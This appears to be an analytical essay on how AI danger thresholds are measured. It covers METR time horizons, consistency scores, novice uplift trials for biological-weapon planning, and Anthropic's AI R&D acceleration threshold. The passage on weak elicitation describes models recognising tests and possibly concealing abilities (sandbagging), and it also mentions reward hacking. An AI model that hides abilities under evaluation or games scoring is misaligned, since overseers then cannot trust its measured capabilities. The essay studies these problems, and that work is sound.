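Longer tasks need more human time. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. At that rate, adding 50 tasks of 40 hours each would take 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. At $150 an hour, that would cost $1.2 million before anyone tested a model. Some attempts would fail, and failed attempts provide no completion time under METR's usual method. In the existing suite, 29% of the task lengths are values supplied by an expert rather than combined from valid measured times.

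*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these weaknesses matter. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were off by as much as individual workers typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

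This is awkward for a pass mark, which depends on the level more than the trend. Correcting for failed attempts would raise a model's published horizon of 30 hours to between 38 and 44 hours, above a limit of 35. If the regulator had set the limit by testing known models on the same tasks, the correction would raise the limit too, and most of the error would cancel out. But the error wouldn't cancel out if legislators had chosen the number for its everyday meaning, such as "a week of human work".

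### Peak ability and reliability

A model that can do something once may not do it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of the 18 models answered every question six times.

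The consistency score for a family is the probability that 16 answers, four to each question, are all correct. For a question that the model got right c times out of six, the probability that four of its answers, picked at random, are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from n. Multiplying this probability across the four questions gives the family's score. A single mistake is expensive. If a model gives 23 correct answers out of 24, its ordinary accuracy is 96%. But for the question with the mistake, only 5 of the 15 possible choices of four answers are all correct, so the family's consistency score is 33%.

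The five leading models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their consistency scores averaged 86%. If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their mistakes cluster. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries.

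The choice of score also changes how far apart models seem, which is Lewis's problem again. On the same answers, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on consistency. The choice can even change how models rank, although in the clearest case among the leaders (GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon) the differences are well within the margin of error.

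These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. People working without tools got 90.8% right on the original question in each family, below the leading models' accuracy. Nobody measured how consistent the people were.

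Whether a pass mark should use peak ability or consistency depends on who suffers from a failure. A company that lets a model pay invoices unsupervised needs it to be right every time. xAI's refusal cut-off was weak because an attacker who can see whether an attack worked, and retry if it didn't, may need only one success.

More tries don't always help, though. GPT-5 failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon, and a few more tries at those would probably have failed too. That is a reason to count successes over repeated attempts instead of estimating them from a single-try score. Tests for dangerous abilities should report the best of many attempts, while tests of safeguards should report how consistently they hold. A 50% time horizon measures neither, so it can be reassuringly short for a model that would succeed at much longer tasks one time in ten.

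### Weak elicitation and recognized tests

The same model can get very different scores depending on how testers run it. Kelly and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. Claude Sonnet 5.5's consistency score was 35.3% at low effort and 67.6% at maximum effort. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort.

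A tester can't correct for this with a standard multiplier. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high added 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 points on questions about images. A pass mark therefore has to specify the effort, the tools and the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could keep a model below the limit by testing it at low effort, even if customers will use it at high effort.

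METR tries to avoid weak elicitation by running each model on a few practice tasks, where it chooses the software that gives the model its tools and fixes spurious failures. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough computing budget and looks for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, which is a long time for a company waiting to release a product.

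Models may also recognize that they are being tested. In a study summarized in METR's *Notes* in November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like bait. If training had given a model a tendency to hide an ability, recognizing a test would let it hide that ability only while being measured. The study doesn't show that models deliberately score low on capability tests.

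Weak elicitation and concealment both lower scores, so a high score is stronger evidence than a low one, once testers have ruled out reward hacks and memorized answers. A model that takes over a hardened computer in a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been given too little time or the wrong tools. A law can reasonably require safeguards when a model scores above a cut-off, but treating a score below the cut-off as proof that the model doesn't need them is much riskier.

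## Trials of how much a model helps a novice

Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. This phrase is about what people achieve with a model, so no benchmark score can be used to determine whether a model meets it. Evaluators need to measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it.

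Researchers measure uplift with controlled trials, comparing the results of novices who attempt a task with the model and novices who attempt it without. Such trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial for Anthropic and none for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### How a trial produces a ratio

The participants stand in for would-be attackers, so researchers recruit people with little relevant experience. Researchers should randomly assign them to work with or without the model, since otherwise the most capable people might choose to use it. Both groups can normally search the internet. Keeping the comparison group away from AI takes some effort, because search engines now show AI-written summaries with their results. The group with the model often gets a version without safeguards, so that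 the trial measures what the model can do and not how often it refuses.

Participants write a plan or practice in a laboratory on harmless substitutes. Experts mark the plan against a rubric, or an instrument tests the laboratory sample. Graders ideally don't know who had the model, because a grader who expects the AI group to do better may mark that group's work more generously.

If the model group averages m<sub>1</sub> and the comparison group averages m<sub>0</sub>, the uplift ratio is

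R = m<sub>1</sub> / m<sub>0</sub>

In trials that participants either pass or fail, the share of participants who pass in each group replaces the group's average. A ratio of the two shares does not show the starting point. Going from 1% to 2.5% and from 25% to 62.5% are both 2.5-fold increases, but the first adds 1.5 percentage points and the second adds 37.5.

A different draw of volunteers would have given a different ratio, so researchers also calculate an interval. For average scores, the usual approximation works with the logarithm of R, whose standard error is

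SE = √((s<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)² + (s<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>)²)

where s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>0</sub> are the standard errors of the two averages. The 95% interval runs from R divided by e<sup>1.96 × SE</sup> to R multiplied by it.

### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic reported such a trial in May 2025, in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through outside firms, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

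| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic judged that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Raw uplift is presumably the difference between the two scores. Anthropic attributed these numbers to "our threat analysis" but didn't show the calculation, so an outsider can't check why the lower limit is 2.8 instead of 2 or 4.

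The trial also could not have shown that a model was over the upper cut-offs. These were a ratio of 5 and a difference of 0.8, which both correspond to a rise from 20% to 100%. The internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have produced a ratio of only 4 and a difference of 0.75. The trial could therefore only have cleared a model or left the question open.

Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so a strict reading of the cut-off would have cleared it. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the cut-off to rule out the danger. Its policy at the time required stricter safeguards if models reached a threshold or if, in Anthropic's words, "we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below" it.

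Other evidence was mixed. On two automated virology exercises, a score under 50% counted towards ruling out the danger and one over 80% towards confirming it. With five attempts at each, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. On 33 knowledge questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well short of Anthropic's cut-off of 27. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical error. If the graders had counted only plans without a critical error, every group would have scored zero and the uplift ratio could not have been calculated.

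Anthropic applied its Level 3 safeguards to Opus 4 without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had prepared the safeguards in advance, which made caution easier. The decision was sensible, but the 2.8 figure contributed little to it.

### What nine people per group can show

The system card doesn't define "±13%". The table gives the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio under three possible meanings, assuming nine people in each group.

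| Meaning of "±13%" | Interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% margin of error on the average | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

For the first row, dividing 13 by the square root of 9 gives a standard error of 4.3 points for each average. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √((4.3/63)² + (4.3/25)²), or about 0.19, and e<sup>1.96 × 0.19</sup> is about 1.44. Dividing 2.53 by 1.44 gives the lower bound of 1.8, and multiplying 2.53 by 1.44 gives the upper bound of 3.6.

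The true ratio could be above or below 2.8 under all three meanings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the internet group, because an error of 4 points is a much larger share of an average of 25 than of one of 63. Under the first meaning, Sonnet 4's interval is 1.2 to 2.5, which fits Anthropic's decision that Sonnet 4 didn't need the stricter safeguards.

A much larger trial could settle the matter. If Opus 4's true ratio were 2.53 and individual scores varied as in the first row, the trial would need about 117 people in each group to bring the top of the interval down to 2.8.

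### From written plans to a laboratory

Carrying out a plan in the laboratory also depends on tacit knowledge, skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic laboratory protocols, some of them with Claude. The model made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Another pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was also too small to give statistically significant results.

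The largest laboratory trial so far ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models, then worked without human guidance on five tasks, including accurate pipetting and keeping cells alive. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

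The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the sequence, so the ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes, the results were compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

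Some results suggested that AI helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, they pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

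The pooled estimate is more informative than the headline result, which some readers may mistake for proof that AI doesn't help. The estimate makes it unlikely that these models give people like the participants a very large benefit. The top of its interval is slightly below Anthropic's 2.8, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the pooled estimate is a ratio of success rates in a laboratory and Anthropic's is a ratio of marks for written plans.

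Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested two groups of novices, 10 without a science background and 47 with one, on eight sets of biology problems. Those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those using only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval includes both 2.8 and 5, so this trial couldn't have placed the models on Anthropic's scale either.

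Both trials used models from about the same period, so the models alone can't explain the gap. One likely reason is that novices can't tell when a model is wrong. In the laboratory trial, models often recommended incorrect materials for one of the harder tasks, and the AI group was no better than the other group at requesting the right ones. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices either didn't draw out the models' best answers or didn't trust them.

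An attacker with months to practice might do better than a paid volunteer after four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and either step could stop a real attacker however much the model helps.

The laboratory trial covered models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added in the final weeks. It did not cover any model released in 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. Anthropic cited such delays as one reason for rewriting its policy that month.

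### Compared with what?

Changing the comparison group can change the uplift ratio as much as changing the model. Compared with using the internet alone, Opus 4's ratio was 2.53, and that of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 in the same round of grading. Compared with using Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4's ratio was about 1.65, which looks safely below a limit of 2.8.

If a company always used its previous model as the baseline, it might never reach the limit. Three 1.65-fold improvements multiply to a 4.5-fold gain over the starting point, although no single release exceeds 2.8. Anthropic avoids this by measuring success against what people could do with the tools of 2023. But a fixed baseline becomes more artificial each year, because researchers have to recreate conditions without capable chatbots. Even in Hong and colleagues' trial, where the study's devices blocked AI tools, 4 of the 76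 people in the internet group reported using AI.

Comparing novices who use AI with experts tests a separate question, whether a model can replace a specialist. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of their problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't consult colleagues. Those conditions fairly test what a specialist knows offhand, but they are a poor test of what one could contribute to a project over a year.

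Companies may also compare a model with its competitors. Anthropic uses the term "marginal risk analysis" for the argument that its systems pose relatively little risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and either model would raise an attacker's chance of success 2.5-fold. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not lower that chance, even though the two models together caused the increase.

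The marginal comparison is reasonable for deciding whether withholding one model would prevent harm, but it is a bad basis for a threshold because the threshold would rise whenever a rival released something dangerous. Anthropic's current policy partly reflects this difference. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when a model's marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the risk report.

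### From uplift to expected harm

An uplift ratio is not yet a risk. In its simplest form, a scenario model connects the two by multiplying:

extra harm per year = attempts × success rate without AI × (R − 1) × harm per success

Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and a success kills a million people on average. If R is 2.5, AI adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. A nine-person trial leaves R uncertain between roughly 1.8 and 3.6, which puts the added deaths between 800 and 2,600. If R is 2.5 but the number of attempts could be anywhere from 1 to 100, the range is 150 to 15,000. The estimate therefore depends more on guesses about attackers than on R, the one input the trial narrows down.

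R in this formula is also a ratio of real-world success rates, which nobody has measured. An attacker must complete many steps, and small gains can compound. If AI raised the chance of success at each of three steps by a factor of 1.42, and the steps were independent, the combined gain would be 2.9-fold. But the steps are probably not independent, because people who are good at one tend to be good at the next. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for their three-task sequence was only 1.32.

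Anthropic used a probabilistic model to estimate Opus 4's real-world uplift from trial results, but admitted that it wasn't sure how the two are related. A year later, its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 still describes factors such as tacit knowledge and access to materials as "difficult to quantify". Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Opus 4.8, reasoning that it was no more capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

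For cyberattacks, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose a more flexible tool, the Bayesian network, in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked events in which each event has a probability that depends on the events leading to it. Analysts can combine test results, crime data and expert opinion in one network, and update it when new evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues apply it to phishing, where criminals send messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money.

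A small network with invented numbers shows how this works. Without AI, 30% of a criminal's messages are convincing, and with AI 80% are. Recipients fall for 10% of convincing messages and 2% of the others. The success rate per message is therefore 4.4% without AI (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%) and 8.4% with it, a 1.9-fold uplift. If AI also lets the criminal send three times as many messages, the number of victims rises 5.7-fold. If defenders use AI to block half of these messages, the increase falls to 2.9-fold.

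Researchers can test how convincing the messages are, and employers can measure how often staff fall for them in a simulated attack. How many more messages criminals will send, and how fast defenders will adapt, are largely matters of expert judgement. For biological weapons, the list of guesses is longer:

- how many people would try, and whether a capable model would tempt more of them
- how likely they are to succeed without AI
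- how long they would persist after failures
- whether they could get materials and avoid detection
- how much harm a successful attack would do.

A company also has to estimate how often its safeguards will work, and that estimate can be wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters didn't run for eleven months on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people used. The company found no clearly concerning misuse. But its February 2026 risk report hadn't considered those platforms, and Anthropic later raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

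Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be numerical even when the numbers are uncertain, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one. A network helps because analysts have to write down each guess, and a critic can then change one and see how much the answer changes. It can't make the guesses more accurate, so the paper offers a method rather than a single definitive limit.

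### The May 2026 rewording

On May 26, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its second threshold, which is for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old wording covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, whom ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* summarizes as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording covers models that can "functionally substitute" for the expertise whose scarcity now prevents such teams from developing these weapons.

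Footnotes to the policy make the new version more specific. The weapon must be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent doctorates from top programs. With the model, the team must be able to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number ("e.g., hundreds") of world-leading specialists.

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and said its earlier conclusions would stand under either wording. But in its policy update log, Anthropic wrote that it "revises" the threshold to track the danger better. "Revises" is more accurate, because some models could meet the old wording and not the new one. For example, if a model cut a project from four years to one for a team that already had a leading specialist, it would have helped significantly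 without replacing the specialist. By August 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic was reporting that its models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but didn't meet the new threshold.

The new wording helps with measurement because it names the comparison. In principle, researchers could give some teams a specialist and others a model, set both a harmless design problem, and check whether the results are equally good. But showing that two groups perform equally well usually takes more participants than showing a large difference between them, and there are only a few hundred specialists to recruit.

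The threshold for known weapons still uses the words "significantly help", but Anthropic no longer needs a measured ratio to apply it. The company treats newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having the abilities the threshold describes and gives them the corresponding safeguards from the start, so it doesn't have to argue over whether 2.53 is close enough to 2.8. The threshold for novel weapons is now the one that could require stronger protection, and nobody has put a number on its phrase "functionally substitute".

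## The threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is set at a factor of two. The company declared on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold. The factor is less precise than it sounds, because since March 2025 Anthropic has three times changed what has to double or what it compares the pace with.

Anthropic first set a threshold for AI research in October 2024. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons: very fast progress could outpace the company's ability to evaluate new risks, and an AI that can do AI research may soon be able to do research in other fields. The policy lists weapons development as one of these fields.

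### Four wordings

| Version | What meets the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI can cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning that effective compute grows as much in one year as in two years at the average 2018–2024 rate |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI |
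| 3.4, July 2026 | The rate must also be twice the fastest extended rate Anthropic observed before AI helped significantly |

Under version 2.1, Anthropic estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average from 2018 to 2024, so the threshold was growth of roughly 1,000-fold in a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept the fixed historical period but replaced effective compute with the vaguer "AI progress". The threshold now depended on whether a model "could" produce the speed-up. Testing this directly would require comparing a year of research that used the model with the same year without it, but a company can observe only one of the two.

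Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) moved the test from a single model to the pace of progress. A doubling of that pace counts only if automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly caused much of the change. The policy also added that the threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

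A footnote explains doubling with an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year because training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. Doubling the pace fits two years' growth into one, so effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. Growth of 18-fold would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace (ln 18 / ln 9).

According to the same footnote, doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling the pace of progress, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the progress. Staff reports of getting twice as much done, which are the easiest evidence to collect, therefore don't show that the threshold has been met.

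Version 3.4 excludes a case, raised in discussion, that version 3.1's comparison counts as a doubling. Suppose a company's capability index used to rise 14 points a year, but would now rise only 7 without AI tools because the easy improvements have run out. If AI tools keep it at 14, progress is twice as fast as it would otherwise be, but no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build something better still.

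That is a sensible reason if the worry is runaway progress. But the revised threshold would miss a company that relied on AI for half its progress, and if whatever was slowing the other half went away, progress could suddenly accelerate. Anthropic also tightened the threshold by requiring that further acceleration seem "likely" to follow, where version 3.1 required only that it "could". These changes took effect on July 8, a week before the date of the models covered by the company's August risk report. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

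### Why doubling progress may take ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of its investigation of Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple production model (an equation linking inputs to output) to estimate how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress has doubled. It starts from

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

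where compute multipliers are improvements in algorithms that make each operation go further. AI research assistants speed up the multipliers but not the delivery of chips. In Anthropic's example, effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, that is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra's own estimate is that multipliers must grow 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain.

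Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of finding multipliers ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. Doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the range is 4 to 9.

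The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing made up for the rising difficulty. When progress speeds up, the difficulty rises faster, but the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI has to supply more labour every year to hold the new pace. Suppose the combined research input, the square root in the formula, previously had to grow by 50% a year. At double the pace, it has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. People and chips still supply a factor of 1.5, so AI has to supply another 1.5. Because of the square root, that takes 2.25 times as much labour from AI each year, so a fourfold gain would have to become ninefold after one year.

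Cotra thinks the gain needed to double the pace of AI progress today may be about tenfold, though she calls this very uncertain. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would have to divide up the work and coordinate.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally. With the labour exponent at 0.5, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 9 times the labour. With an exponent of 0.7 it would take about 5 times, and with 0.3 about 39 times. The model gives good reason to think that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than double the labour, but it can't establish that the right multiple is ten.

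### Twelve times faster, by their own account

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report getting about 12 times as much done with the company's internal models, which is close to her tenfold estimate. This is weak support for her estimate, which comes from assumed exponents, because the staff figure reflects people's impressions of their own work. METR has previously found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

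Code output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), writing at METR, compares this figure with the period from 2021 to 2024 and tries to work out what it means for research. If each line is as good and as concise as before, every model Kwa considers implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. This condition is demanding, because an AI can write a long program where a person would have written a short one. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

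A controlled trial would avoid these problems by timing similar tasks with and without AI. In early 2025 METR ran one and found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower, with an interval from 2% to 39%. It ran another later that year, but the results were much harder to interpret because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes changed who took part, and couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

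### Measuring the slope

Anthropic's policy asks about the pace of capabilities, so METR looked for the pace in benchmark scores. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The calculation compares the slope of the scores over time before October 2025 with the slope since then:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

If the index rose 14 points a year before that date and 27 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. The ratio is meaningful only if points are equal units, which Lewis doubted. Anthropic's example of doubling uses effective compute, which agrees with the index only if multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points.

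METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after eleven weeks with access to some of Anthropic's internal data. The table combines figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
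|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | About 1.7 |

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but the evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate capabilities", which should include work that benchmarks cover badly, such as deciding which experiments to run.

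The interval is too wide to settle whether the ratio has passed 2. Treated as a rough probability distribution, it gives about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more troubling because it comes from the analyst's choices, so collecting more scores wouldn't necessarily narrow it.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores may be the better guide to real progress. The remaining possibility is that Anthropic has accelerated more than its competitors.

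Counting unreleased models makes a large difference to whether AI progress appears to have sped up. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace hadn't changed. A one-off jump and a lasting speedup can look alike for a year. If an index normally rises 14 points a year and one unusually good model adds another 7, the year's gain is 21 points, or 1.5 times the normal pace, but the next year's is 14 again. The newer internal scores make a one-off jump less plausible.

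The date assigned to a model affects the slope. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, calls the day when most Anthropic employees first got access to a model one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Release dates could hide an acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's models gain 28 points in 12 months, but the company waits three months longer to release the last model than it did the first. Measured by release dates, the gain takes 15 months, so a slope of 28 points a year appears to be 22.4.

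### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing so much of it to AI.

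If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, other factors added 0.18, so the pace without AI would be 1.18. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives about 1.6, so AI would have raised the pace by about 60%. On this reading, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier pace before progress was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's policy requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate without AI and the fastest earlier rate. METR's central figures fall well short of the first requirement, at 1.6 times, and slightly short of the second, at 1.9 times.

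METR may have meant the 80% less literally than this. Cotra compared the measured pace with the earlier sustained rate and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Both calculations use the same findings, so the disagreement is mostly about how to read the definition. It also suggests that the comparison with a world without AI, which was already in version 3.1, kept Anthropic below the threshold, rather than the wording added in July. That comparison is the harder one to satisfy when factors other than AI are also speeding up progress.

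The policy's last requirement is that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Cotra argues that models will speed up researchers more and more as they improve, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Her own production model gives a reason to be cautious about extrapolating, because in the example above, AI's contribution to labour has to more than double every year just to keep progress at its new pace. Whether progress accelerates further depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than that, and we can't tell this from a ratio of slopes.

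### The February report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the report and agreed with this conclusion, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. If METR had relied only on the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed.

Most of the criticism concerned a survey of 16 staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". By the formula for failure-free tests, even 16 genuine answers of "no" from randomly chosen staff would be consistent with up to about 17% of their colleagues answering "yes". METR also pointed out that the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before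 it could automate all of it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that, besides the survey, Anthropic used internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, some of which METR had seen. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Opus 4.6, also supported Anthropic's conclusion. METR expected the company to revise the public report in line with changes the two had discussed. This is a fairly good outcome for a review, but it also shows that Anthropic had published a correct conclusion without enough evidence for readers to check it.

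### From "not yet by a factor of 2" to "met"

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In its risk report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that the same report showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

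The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought it was more likely too high than too low. But the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

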